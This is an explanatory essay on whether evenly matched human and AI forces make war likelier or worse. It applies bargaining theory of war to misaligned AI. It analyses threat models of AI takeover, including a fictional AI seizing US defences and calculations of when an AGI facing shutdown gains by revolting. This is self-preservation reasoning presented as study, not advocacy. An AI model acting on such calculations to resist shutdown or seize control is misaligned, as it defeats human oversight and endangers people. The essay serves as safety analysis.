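# The stability of conflicts between evenly matched human and AI forces

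## What an evenly matched conflict between humans and AI would be

An evenly matched conflict between humans and AI, or a conflict at parity, is a hypothetical war in which each side has roughly a 50% chance of winning. The opposite is asymmetry, where one side would very probably win. Humanity has never fought a war against AI systems, so predictions about whether parity would make one more or less dangerous have to rest on theory, past wars between states, wargames and the autonomous weapons that armies already use.

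The question of whether rivals are more stable when evenly matched is much older than AI. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) describes a long dispute about it among scholars of international relations. The balance-of-power school expects more stability when rivals are equals, and the preponderance-of-power school expects more when one of them is far stronger. Earlier empirical studies disagreed. Siverson and Tennefoss found equal power more stable, while Kim and Moul found the reverse.

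In formal work on war, a side's "power" is its chance of victory. Its wealth, number of soldiers and intelligence affect that chance but are not themselves power. An AI system could plan better than every human general and still have a poor chance of winning if humans could cut off its electricity.

### Who would be fighting whom

People use the phrase "war between humans and AI" for three different kinds of war. The main case is a war between humanity and misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. We can describe AI systems as having goals without a theory of machine minds. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, infers preferences from behaviour, which requires only that AI systems reliably act as if they pursued some goal.

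*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a 2025 paper in *AI and Society* by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers AI systems that have human-level power, have goals that conflict with human ones, and can predict what others will do and plan around it. Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, violent, sustained conflict fought for some goal, and he allows that one powerful agent, a swarm of identical copies or an AI government might wage it. He leaves out systems much weaker than humans, which would pose little threat, and systems so much stronger that they would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. His arguments therefore apply to an even match, but also to a wide range of less even ones.

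A war in which a state sends autonomous weapons against another state's human-crewed forces is quite different. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a human decision on each engagement, but it does not fight for goals of its own. Such a war can provide evidence about how machines and crews fare against each other and whether front lines tend to stop moving, but little about what an AI side would accept in a settlement, because governments would negotiate the terms.

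Another case is war between two states that both rely on AI to advise, plan or command. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text on the US Marine Corps University website, describes a fictional example. An American system persuades American leaders that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart, and on 27 May 2030 it takes full control of US defences. Within twelve hours the Chinese system judges the threat to be nearly certain and responds worldwide. The two systems wreck each other and almost all advanced technology, leaving the people they did not directly harm with roughly seventeenth-century technology. The story proves nothing about what real systems would do, but wargames and experiments with AI advisers offer some evidence. That evidence also bears on the main case, because it concerns how machines make decisions under threat.

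These wars differ in whose goals the fighting serves. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, any bargain is with the people who control it. But the distinction can become unclear during a war. In the 2030 scenario, the American system starts as an instrument of the US government, and by the end it is hard to say whose goals the war serves.

### What "dangerous" can mean

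Someone who calls parity dangerous may mean that war is likely, that war would destroy a great deal, or that humans would fare badly. These dangers need not occur together. Two heavily armed rivals may be very unlikely to fight and yet ruin each other if they do. A war in which AI systems disabled every army on Earth in an afternoon would destroy very little, but it would be about as bad for humans as a war can be if the victors had no use for people.

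Writers on the subject often conflate the meanings. Power transition theory, which explains great wars by the rise of challengers to a dominant state, is an example. According to a University of Hawaii summary of the theory, war is most likely, longest and largest when a dissatisfied challenger comes close to parity with the dominant state. This combines a claim about likelihood with a claim about destruction, and either could be true without the other. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* addresses only likelihood, arguing that the probability of war rises when contenders reach parity, and also when the challenger arms faster than the dominant power.

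How humans fare is the meaning easiest to overlook, because an outcome without war can look like a success and still be bad for them. Mohseni's central observation is that bargaining guarantees a side only what it would get if the talks failed, and a strong opponent can make that much worse than what the side had before the two met. Humans and AI could therefore reach a peaceful agreement that wastes nothing and is acceptable to both, but leaves humans worse off than they were before AI.

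### The bargaining model of war

Most of the arguments about parity start from a model whose standard statement is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and resources, and both sides know this beforehand. Whatever division of territory or influence the war ends in, both would have been better off agreeing to it at the start without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to find a deal that was better for both, not just that fighting might benefit them.

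In his illustration, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 percent chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than $30. Every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than a fight. The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a slightly different version. Two sides, A and B, dispute a good worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p. Instead of an entry fee, the war destroys a share d of the good, and the winner takes the rest.

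A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war, and will refuse any smaller share. B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Since B gets whatever A does not, B will accept any division that leaves A with no more than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range for A's share runs from the first of these limits to the second:

p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The upper end of the range minus the lower end equals d, so the range is as wide as the share that war would destroy, whatever the value of p. The following figures assume d = 0.2.

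| A's chance of winning | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Bargaining range (A's share) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.20 |

A change in the odds of winning shifts the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but doesn't shrink it. The range is as wide at parity as at nine to one, so parity alone explains neither war nor peace. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, make the same point about the balance of power in general. They also note that a deal giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning is always better for both than fighting.

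Goldstein's preprint gives the range as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), but the upper limit is wrong. (1 − p)(1 − d) is the minimum share B needs, so the most A can have is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The error matters for evenly matched conflicts because, with d = 0.2 and even odds, both of the preprint's limits equal 0.40, which would wrongly imply that parity leaves only one possible peaceful division. The error doesn't affect Goldstein's own argument, which requires only that a range exists.

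Although the odds leave the width of the range alone, they matter a great deal for who gets what. Let A be the AI side. At even odds humans keep between 0.40 and 0.60 of whatever is in dispute, and at nine to one against them they keep between 0.08 and 0.28. In Fearon's version lopsided odds can produce outright surrender. If one player has a 90 percent chance of winning the $100, a fight is worth minus $10 to the other, who would sooner hand over everything. No war occurs in either example, and the weaker side does badly in both. (A small share need not mean poverty. In Mohseni's model AI can make resources more productive, and if it made them four times as productive, humans would need only a quarter of them to live as well as before.)

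The current division of the disputed good also matters. Powell calls a side dissatisfied if it expects more from war than it has now. Suppose that AI systems own nothing and then reach even odds of winning a war. They would be dissatisfied until they held 0.40 of the good. Humanity would still gain by conceding that much, because it would keep 0.60 and could expect only 0.40 from war. But that is an enormous concession, and most people don't think of a "balance" as even power with a lopsided division of property.

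The table holds d, the share of the good that a war destroys, fixed at 0.2, but d may depend on how evenly matched the sides are. If even fights last longer and destroy 0.3 of the good, the range at parity widens to 0.35 to 0.65. A more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting, so the same condition can make war both more destructive and less likely. If one side wins 99 times in 100 and the war destroys a hundredth of the good, the range is only about 0.98 to 0.99. As in Goldstein's ants example, the stronger side then gains almost nothing by making a deal.

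Fearon's result also assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it, that neither side prefers a fifty-fifty chance of everything to a certain half, and that the good is divisible. Fearon considered these three assumptions mild for states. Baliga and Sjöström add that the standard model has exactly two sides, each acting as a unit, and treats war as a single lottery that ends the game. For AI, the assumption of two unified sides is by far the hardest to accept.

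### Why two sides might fight anyway

If a better deal than war always exists, something must stop the two sides from reaching or keeping it. The literature contains two standard explanations.

One is disagreement about the odds. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give $80 to both. With d = 0.2, the range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent, so even two equals who each put their chances at 65 percent have no split they would both accept.

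Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its untested army had improved. If Japan had told the Russians this, they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. Fearon thought earlier writers had missed that ignorance alone is not a sufficient cause of war, since the sides could talk. It becomes sufficient when each side has private information and reasons to hide or exaggerate it.

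The other reason is a commitment problem. A deal better than war exists, but one side cannot be trusted to keep it. This can happen even when both sides agree about the odds. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise not to.

The same logic can lead two exactly equal armies to war. Say that a side wins 70 percent of the time if it strikes first and 30 percent if it waits, and that fighting loses each side the equivalent of 10 percent of what is in dispute. Each side then needs at least 60 percent of what is in dispute before the other can be sure it won't attack. No division gives both sides that much, although an even split would suit both better than war if they could rely on it.

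Some lists of the causes of conflict also include disputes over things that cannot be shared. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, counts them among the factors that could promote conflict between humans and AI agents. Powell argues that such disputes are really commitment problems. Two sides could draw lots for an indivisible prize and avoid the losses of a war, but the loser may not honour the result.

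Disagreement about the odds and commitment problems can each arise under any balance of power. Anyone who thinks the balance matters therefore has to explain how it makes one of these failures more likely, or else mean something other than likelihood by "dangerous". Those who fear an even match most argue that equals can both expect to win and that neither can finish the war quickly. Goldstein's argument that bargaining is unusually fragile between humans and AI of comparable power supports them. Those who fear unequal power more are mainly concerned with how humans fare once they have no leverage, meaning that the AI side needs nothing from them and they can't inflict serious losses on it. Mohseni's argument gives reason for this concern. Others think the balance at any one moment matters less than how fast it is changing, because, as Powell argues, large and rapid shifts in power make promises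 between rivals impossible to believe.

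## The view that an even match is the most dangerous condition

The modern case against parity goes back to A. F. K. Organski's textbook *World Politics* (1958), which introduced power transition theory. Organski argued that war becomes more likely when contending groups of states have similar political, economic and military capabilities, and that a clear imbalance best preserves peace. Most of the arguments that followed are also about how likely war is.

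Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid, with one dominant power at the top, the other great powers below it and weaker states at the bottom. A rising power has little reason to challenge the existing order unless it is dissatisfied with it, and it gains the strength to do so as it nears the dominant power's level. Organski expected a dissatisfied challenger to attack while it was still weaker than the dominant power.

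In a conflict between humans and AI, humanity would be the dominant power and the AI side the challenger. Misaligned AI systems would probably be dissatisfied, especially if people could switch them off at will and they could not legally own anything. On Organski's reasoning, the danger would peak as AI systems neared human power, and they would strike first. But parity alone isn't enough, because AI systems that were content with their position would have no reason to fight.

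The theory rests on a narrow set of cases, nearly all of them European and from after the 1820s, as the political scientists Xinru Ma and David Kang wrote in 2024. Organski also explains why the challenger wants more, but not why the leader would refuse. In the bargaining model, a challenger that reaches even odds can demand a larger share, and the leader loses less by conceding it than by fighting.

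### Disagreement about who is stronger

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey offered an explanation for the refusal in *The Causes of War* (1973). He began with how wars end because, he argued, fighting reveals the two sides' relative power, which is very hard to measure beforehand. To find out whether equal or unequal power keeps the peace, we should therefore compare what followed wars that ended in deadlock with what followed those that ended in a rout.

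Eighteenth-century wars were often inconclusive, and the peace after them was short. The War of the Austrian Succession began within five years of the War of the Polish Succession. It ended in 1748 with a treaty that mostly confirmed the status quo, and the Seven Years' War followed eight years later. The 1802 Peace of Amiens, which left France dominant on the continent and Britain dominant at sea, lasted little more than a year. By contrast, the wars that ended in 1815, 1871, 1918 and 1945 left one side crushed, and Blainey counted the years after them among Europe's most pronounced periods of peace. He concluded that a clear preponderance of power tends to promote peace.

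This comparison is weaker than it looks. The peace after 1918 lasted about twenty years, not much longer than the fifteen years after 1763 that Blainey calls short. A badly defeated country has usually lost its army and much of its wealth, which could keep it from fighting again whatever its leaders believe about relative strength.

Blainey's explanation has been more influential. He called war "a dispute about the measurement of power". Leaders act on what they believe about the balance of power, which may be far from the truth. Blainey compared diplomats to merchants who trade in boundaries and spheres of influence, and whose prices depend on how strong they think their countries are. If both sides overrate themselves, both ask too much and the talks fail. The same beliefs make each side confident about fighting. France and Prussia both went to war in 1870 fairly sure of winning. Fighting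 brings the two sides' estimates together, and once the estimates agree, the sides can make peace.

In *The Causes of intrastate war*, a critique that tests the idea on civil wars, Mark summarises it as a simple rule that war is likely when two sides disagree about their relative strength and peace is likely when they agree. Under this rule, two sides that both knew they were equal should be at peace, so parity is dangerous only if it makes agreement harder. Intuitively, it should. When two sides are close, a small misjudgement is enough for each to think itself the stronger, but when one side is ten times as strong, the weaker would have to make an enormous mistake to think so.

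Some of Blainey's other observations suggest worse prospects for humans and AI. He thought that contradictory estimates matter little between countries that have hardly any contact, such as Prussia and Afghanistan in the nineteenth century, but a great deal between neighbours. Humans and AI systems would be more like neighbours, because they would share networks, power supplies and an economy. He also cited the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued in 1904 that exact knowledge of comparative strength is the best way to prevent war, but that often only war can provide it. Humans and AI have not fought a war that could have given them this knowledge.

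### Goldstein's case for AI

Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI, but only to systems in the "middle" of the range of power, neither far weaker nor far stronger than humans. Such systems could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks and chemical or biological terrorism. If they were misaligned, they would have to decide whether to fight humans, make a deal or wait. For much stronger systems the decision would be trivial, because the losses from fighting shrink as the gap in power grows.

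The strongest systems are left out because a conflict with them would not be a war in which both sides had a real decision to make, not because humans would be safe from them.

Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds of a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to judge. Rival states have often fought before, sometimes over the same land, but humans and AI systems have not. The weapons would also be unfamiliar, since a chemical weapon that kills people may not affect software. The two sides might fight over information or control of the internet instead of territory. Governments often know roughly what a rival army has bought, but AI developers measure their systems with tests such as multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of winning a war from those scores.

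The systems are also opaque. Even their developers have little insight into how they would pursue a goal, because their plans come from training rather than a programmer's instructions. A system that was predictable in testing may adopt a surprising strategy in a new setting. It may also make decisions in nanoseconds, and nobody knows how much of an advantage that would be in a war.

Both sides might be equally unsure of the outcome but estimate about the same odds, in which case they could still make a deal. Goldstein recognises this and gives separate reasons to expect their estimates to diverge.

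One is that AI systems and humans may reason differently and draw different conclusions from the same evidence. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure it, and AI systems that learned largely from human writing might think about war much as people do.

Humans may also be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be full agents, and leaders who assume that AI will always be docile may in effect treat their own victory as certain. Finally, each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, as states do, and a bluff is harder to detect when each side knows so little about what the other can do.

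Goldstein concludes that humans and AI are unusually likely to disagree about the odds of winning. He doesn't compare the likelihood of war at different balances of power, and most of his reasons apply at any balance. For example, an AI system's opacity doesn't depend on whether its side has a 50 or a 90 percent chance of winning. To draw a conclusion about parity from his argument, we need to know whether the same errors do more harm when the sides are evenly matched.

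### How much error it takes

With d = 0.2, the two sides can make a deal only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.25. The true chances add up to 1, so no deal is possible once the two sides' overestimates total more than 0.25.

At even odds, an overestimate of just over 0.125 by each side is enough. At 0.9 to 0.1, the stronger side can overestimate by at most 0.1, because no estimate can exceed 1, so the weaker side has to overestimate by more than 0.15.

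| True chances (stronger, weaker) | Stronger side's estimate of its own chance | Weaker side's estimate must exceed | Weaker side's error must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Neither Blainey nor Goldstein makes this calculation, which only illustrates their argument. The difference between parity and nine to one is small, and there is no difference until the stronger side's chance of winning passes 0.875.

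The intuition about parity seems so much stronger than this because people picture two sides that both expect to win. At even odds, slight overconfidence on each side is enough to produce that, while at nine to one the weaker side would have to overestimate its chances by more than 40 percentage points. But war doesn't require both sides to expect to win. Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* that the two estimates only have to be inconsistent with each other. A side that has a 10 percent chance and believes it has 30 percent still expects to lose, but it may demand more than a confident opponent will give.

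Parity looks worse if the sides misjudge their relative strength rather than the odds directly. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. At parity, the bargaining range vanishes once each side overrates its strength relative to the other's by a factor of more than about 1.7. At nine to one, the factor would have to be about 3.5. These figures depend on the assumed link between strength and victory, but they give the fear of parity a sounder basis, because a given mistake about strength changes a side's estimated chance of winning most when the odds are nearly even.

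The destructiveness of war has the opposite effect, because a more destructive war leaves a wider bargaining range. If a one-sided war would destroy 0.01 of what is in dispute, overestimates that add up to little more than 0.01 can rule out a deal, but if an even war would destroy 0.3 of it, they have to add up to about 0.43.

Human overconfidence doesn't make an even match especially dangerous either. If humans are certain they will win, no deal is possible once the AI side puts its own chance of winning above 0.25. An AI side that correctly judged its chance to be 0.1 could still make a deal, but one that correctly judged it to be 0.5 or 0.9 could not. So overconfidence could cause war at parity, but also when the AI side was far stronger, in which case humans would very probably lose.

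### Whether both sides could stay optimistic

Fey and Ramsay argue that optimism on both sides wouldn't lead rational opponents to war. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Someone who considers only their own number would play on a 4, 5 or 6.

But Alice knows that Bob won't play on a 3 or less. If he agrees to play, her 4 can at best tie, so she should play only on a 5 or 6. Bob can reason the same way about her, so a 5 is a bad bet too. That leaves only 6s, and two 6s tie and cost both players the fee, so nobody should play. In the same way, a country that sees its rival ready to fight should infer that the rival knows something it doesn't, and lower its estimate of its own chances.

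The result holds when both sides know that war is wasteful, either can choose a settlement instead, and they start with the same beliefs and differ only in what each has privately learned. It also holds under some irrationality, such as a tendency to ignore bad news. Goldstein cites this article when he says that a side which massively overestimates its chances will expect more from war than its opponent would reasonably offer, but the article's main result is that such optimism should correct itself before the fighting starts.

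His argument can survive this, because Fey and Ramsay also show that war may still occur if the two sides start with different beliefs that no private information explains. AI systems and humans might well start with such beliefs if they reason in very different ways. But much of the argument then depends on the difference in reasoning, for which there is the least evidence. Under Fey and Ramsay's conditions, an opaque opponent and a lack of precedent would not be enough to cause war.

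*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) rejects Fey and Ramsay's conditions on the grounds that they let either side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In the model the paper defends, one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war. The side making the offer doesn't know how strong its opponent is, so it may rationally risk an offer that a strong opponent would refuse.

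Suppose, in this model, that the AI side is either strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and that humans think the two equally likely. Humans then give the AI side an even chance of winning overall. If each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of what is in dispute by fighting, a strong AI side will settle for 0.6 of it and a weak one for 0.2.

Humans can offer 0.6, which guarantees peace and leaves them 0.4, or they can offer 0.2. If the AI side is weak, it accepts the low offer and humans keep 0.8. If it is strong, it fights, and the war is worth 0.2 to humans. The low offer has an even chance of leading to war, but humans make it because it is worth 0.5 to them on average, more than the safe 0.4. War can therefore happen even when both sides are rational and an honest exchange of information would resolve their disagreement.

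In Slantchev and Tarar's model, the low offer pays when the probability that the opponent is strong is below a threshold:

(strong side's chance − weak side's chance) ÷ (strong side's chance − weak side's chance + both sides' costs)

In the example, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds. The formula includes the gap between the strong and weak possibilities but not the average odds. If humans knew that the AI side's chance was either 0.85 or 0.95, the threshold would fall to one third, and they would make the safe offer if the two possibilities were equally likely.

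Parity leaves room for a much wider gap. Two equally likely possibilities that average 0.5 can be as far apart as 0 and 1, while two that average 0.9 can be no further apart than 0.8 and 1. That favours the view that an even match is dangerous, but the danger here depends on the balance as humans see it. Suppose they think the AI side's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and it is really 0.9. They will gamble as if they faced an equal and end up in a war they have a 10 percent chance of winning. In this model, the worst case for humans is an AI side much stronger than they realise.

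### Uncertainty and caution

People may also respond to uncertainty by avoiding war. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) note that scholars disagree about whether uncertainty about a war's outcome causes miscalculation or caution, and argue that states are on average prudent. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that their study found states opt out of wars whose outcomes are uncertain, especially once the analysis accounts for other countries that might join. If AI conflicts worked the same way, the lack of precedent and the unfamiliar weapons that worry Goldstein would give both sides a reason to hold back.

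A model in Taylor's *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) suggests the opposite. In it, a government divides resources with an opposing group whose military power it doesn't know. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when its uncertainty is low, but is willing to risk war when its uncertainty is high. This is much like the choice between offering 0.6 and offering 0.2. A government facing an armed group inside its own territory may also resemble a human–AI conflict more closely than two states do. However, Taylor's result comes from a model, whereas Bas and Schub studied what states have done.

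Confidence that exceeds the evidence may be more dangerous than doubt. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty about an opponent's forces promotes peace when the available information justifies it, but can make war more likely when leaders think their information is more precise than it is. He finds this error most common when the people who run a country's diplomacy have no part in the estimates, and when leaders have no combat experience. No leader has experience of fighting AI systems. Even at parity, leaders who admitted they didn't know the odds might therefore be safer than leaders who felt sure of them. Human caution could not rule out war, though, because the AI side could also start one, and there is no record of how AI systems would behave when unsure of winning.

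## The view that unequal power is more dangerous

Balance-of-power theory holds that a state much stronger than its neighbours will eventually use its strength against them, and that they will arm or form alliances to prevent this. On this view, peace is safest when no side can expect to defeat the others. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist behind the best-known modern version of the theory, argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that states run risks with too much power as well as too little, because weakness tempts others to attack and great strength frightens them into arming.

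In a 1981 paper on nuclear weapons, quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), Waltz wrote that the biggest international dangers come from the strongest states. His *Structural Realism after the Cold War* gives the reason: "Unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." Good intentions don't remove the danger, because a dominant state pursues peace and justice as it defines them, and nobody can stop it when they disagree. The same would be true of a dominant AI system with mostly benign goals.

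Waltz observed that powerful states often get their way peacefully where weaker ones would fail or have to fight. The United States undermined Salvador Allende, Chile's elected president, without openly using force, so those years would appear peaceful in a count of wars. Humans could similarly lose control to a much stronger AI side without any fighting.

The theory's claim that unequal power is dangerous applies better to humans and AI than its solution, which is a coalition against the stronger side. Coalitions formed against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler because other strong states could join them. In a conflict between humanity and AI, humans' only possible allies would be other AI systems. Balances also take time to form, and Waltz admitted that his theory can't be used to predict how long. Sometimes they never form, as when Rome conquered its rivals around the Mediterranean and the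 state of Qin conquered the rest of China.

### Deterrence

The case against unequal power also includes the claim that it makes war more likely. A side considering an attack weighs its expected gains against its expected losses, and deterrence works when the expected losses are larger. John Mearsheimer's book *Conventional Deterrence* (1984), about confrontations between large armies without nuclear weapons, concluded that deterrence is very likely to fail when one side has an overwhelming advantage. In an interview with Strategic Studies Quarterly (2018), Mearsheimer gave the example of Germany's invasion of Poland in September 1939. Germany's forces were larger and better, and the Soviet Union had promised to attack Poland too.

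Hitler wanted to attack France soon after conquering Poland, but his generals resisted because they weren't confident of success. France was a much closer match for Germany than Poland had been, and deterrence held through the winter. It failed in May 1940, once Germany had a plan for a quick victory. Mearsheimer argues more broadly that industrial states attack each other when they expect a short war with limited losses and hold back when they expect a war of attrition.

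Parity therefore deters mainly because evenly matched sides tend to expect a long war. If an AI side expected a cyberattack to decide the war within hours, one way or the other, even odds would deter it less. Mearsheimer raised a version of this problem when he asked whether a cyberattack could paralyse an army so thoroughly that whoever struck first would win, and he said he didn't know. He also said that autonomous weapons and AI would make conventional deterrence neither more nor less likely to work, but he was answering a question about weapons that states control.

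Weaker sides also attack sometimes. Mearsheimer cites Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973, whose leaders thought military success unlikely but went to war because their political reasons for fighting were so strong. Deterrence requires war to look worse than peace, so a side that finds peace intolerable may fight despite poor odds.

A weak state can also deter a far stronger one. Strategic Studies Quarterly asked Mearsheimer whether the overwhelming American advantage over North Korea meant that deterrence would fail there. He thought an American attack was unlikely, because North Korea could use its 20 to 60 nuclear weapons against South Korea and Japan, and because China would surely intervene. North Korea would very probably lose a war with the United States, but it could do extreme damage in the process. Waltz thought nuclear weapons make war less likely by making it more destructive. His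 co-author Scott Sagan disagrees, and argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that their spread makes the world less stable.

People often use "power" to mean both a side's chance of winning and the harm it can do while losing. The North Korean case shows that these are different, and much of the argument against unequal power depends on the harm a losing side can do.

### How much leverage humans need

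Mohseni's model is about what the weaker side can get in peacetime. It divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI side that cares only about its own goal, to find out whether the AI side would ever leave humans enough to live as well as they did before AI.

If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, a share of 0.2 is enough. Two other quantities determine whether the AI side will concede that share. One is its independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. The other is the cost humans could impose on it if bargaining failed, also as a fraction of its full output. Mohseni shows that humans can stay as well off as before only if

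share humans need < (1 − AI's independence) + cost humans can impose

The first term on the right is the AI side's dependence on humans. Suppose the AI side would produce 100 units if it had all the resources and full human cooperation. If it leaves humans a share of 0.2 and they cooperate, it produces 80. An AI side that is 70 percent independent would produce only 70 alone, so it gains by conceding that share. One that is 90 percent independent would produce 90 alone, so it has no reason to concede the share unless humans can reduce that output by more than 10 units.

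| AI's independence | Cost humans can impose | AI's output without a deal | AI's output if humans get 0.2 | Would it concede 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90 | 80 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 75 | 80 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 85 | 80 | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75 | 80 | Yes |

(For the AI side to get the full benefit of human cooperation, 0.2 must also be enough to sustain the labour and institutions it relies on.)

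The AI side's capability doesn't appear directly in the condition. An AI side that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much with human help and ten times as much without it, so the ratio between the two stays the same. But a threat to destroy a fixed amount gets weaker as output grows. If humans can destroy 15 units when full output is 100, they can destroy 15% of it. When full output reaches 1,000, the same damage is 1.5%. To keep this kind of leverage, humans would have to increase the damage they can do as fast as the AI side increases its output.

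Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI side that bargains hard enough can limit humans to what they would get if talks failed or to the minimum that keeps them productive, whichever is more. Competition among humans makes this worse. If the AI side needs chips and several identical groups can supply them, the groups will undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group that controls a supply the AI side can't get elsewhere would do much better, but everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill for any share of the benefit.

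Mohseni measures leverage rather than the odds of winning a war, but the bargaining model can connect the two. If the AI side is fully independent, humans can affect it only by fighting. Suppose a war would destroy 0.2 of the resources. At even odds, the AI side would concede up to 0.60 of the resources to avoid the war, which is three times what humans need. At nine to one in its favour, it would concede only up to 0.28, which is barely enough for humans even if they get the best deal available.

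Parity doesn't guarantee humans the 0.2 either. In the simple bargaining model they could insist on 0.40 at even odds, because each additional unit is worth as much to them as the last. Mohseni instead computes human welfare from a share x as 1 − e^(−5x) when AI makes resources five times as productive, so the first units matter far more than later ones. Under that formula, a 50 percent chance of keeping the 0.8 that survives the war is worth only as much to humans as a guaranteed share of about 0.14, so people who are afraid of losing everything might accept a share that small.

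Mohseni's model assumes, rather than shows, that humans will lose their leverage. It assumes that AI systems become more independent as they become more capable, and that the losses humans can inflict on them shrink relative to what they produce. The assumption about independence would fail if new tasks that only people could do kept appearing, but it would probably hold if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing.

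Biology and economic history have examples of partners that declined or disappeared once they were no longer needed. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, the part of the cell that usually supplies its energy, after it acquired another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, however, people might be able to make replacing them difficult.

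### An AI that humans may switch off

Mohseni compares possible peace deals but doesn't model the decision to revolt. Saklakov (2026) models that decision in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI system powerful enough to consider taking control from humans. In this model, the AGI earns one unit of reward for each time step it keeps running. If it obeys, humans may shut it down at any step, after which it earns nothing. If it revolts, it loses some reward once and then runs forever.

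The system also discounts the future, so that a reward one step away counts for slightly less than a reward now. In Saklakov's main example the discount factor is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent a step. Obeying is then worth

1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25

where one 0.99 is the discount factor and the other is the chance of surviving each step. A revolt gives up the current step's reward but removes the risk of shutdown, so freedom is worth

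0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 99

minus the cost of the revolt. The system gains from revolting if that cost is below 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. Less patient systems will pay much less. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk of shutdown the limit is about 3.7, and a system with a discount factor of 0.5 wouldn't revolt even for free when the risk was 50 percent.

Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the system and trying to shut it down first. Peace can be an equilibrium only if revolt would leave the system worse off. Otherwise, people who understand its incentives will strike before it does. Revolt would leave an aligned system worse off because, in the model, harming humans carries an enormous penalty for it.

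These results assume that any revolt succeeds, which is as unequal as a conflict can be. Saklakov leaves out failed revolts, but it is easy to add them. Suppose that a revolt succeeds with probability q, costs nothing, and leaves the system with nothing if it fails. It is then worth 99q, and the system should revolt only if

99q > 50.25

so q must exceed about 0.51. At even odds revolt is worth 49.5, slightly less than obedience, and the system holds back. At nine to one in its favour revolt is worth 89.1, and the system would pay up to about 39 units for the attempt. If a revolt cost 10 units whether it succeeded or not, the system would need a chance of success above 0.61.

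This extension supports the claim that an AI side with much better odds is more likely to start a war than one with even odds. But it also predicts that a system with a 10 percent chance of winning would obey, so inequality in humanity's favour is safer than parity. The danger rises with the AI side's strength and does not peak at parity.

The result at even odds is fragile, because it depends on the risk of shutdown.

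| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of obeying | Chance of success needed for a costless revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 0.51 |
| 2% | 33.6 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 0.17 |

(The discount factor is 0.99 throughout.)

If humans raise the risk of shutdown from 1 to 2 percent, a system with even odds of winning gains by revolting. At 5 percent, it will revolt even if its odds are only about one in five. Its situation is then like Japan's in 1941, when peace looked bad enough to make a probable defeat look acceptable. Parity restrains an AI side only if the system expects enough from obedience to have something to lose, and each shutdown gives the surviving systems reason to expect less. But humans can't simply stop shutting systems down, because shutdown is one of the main ways to deal with a dangerous system.

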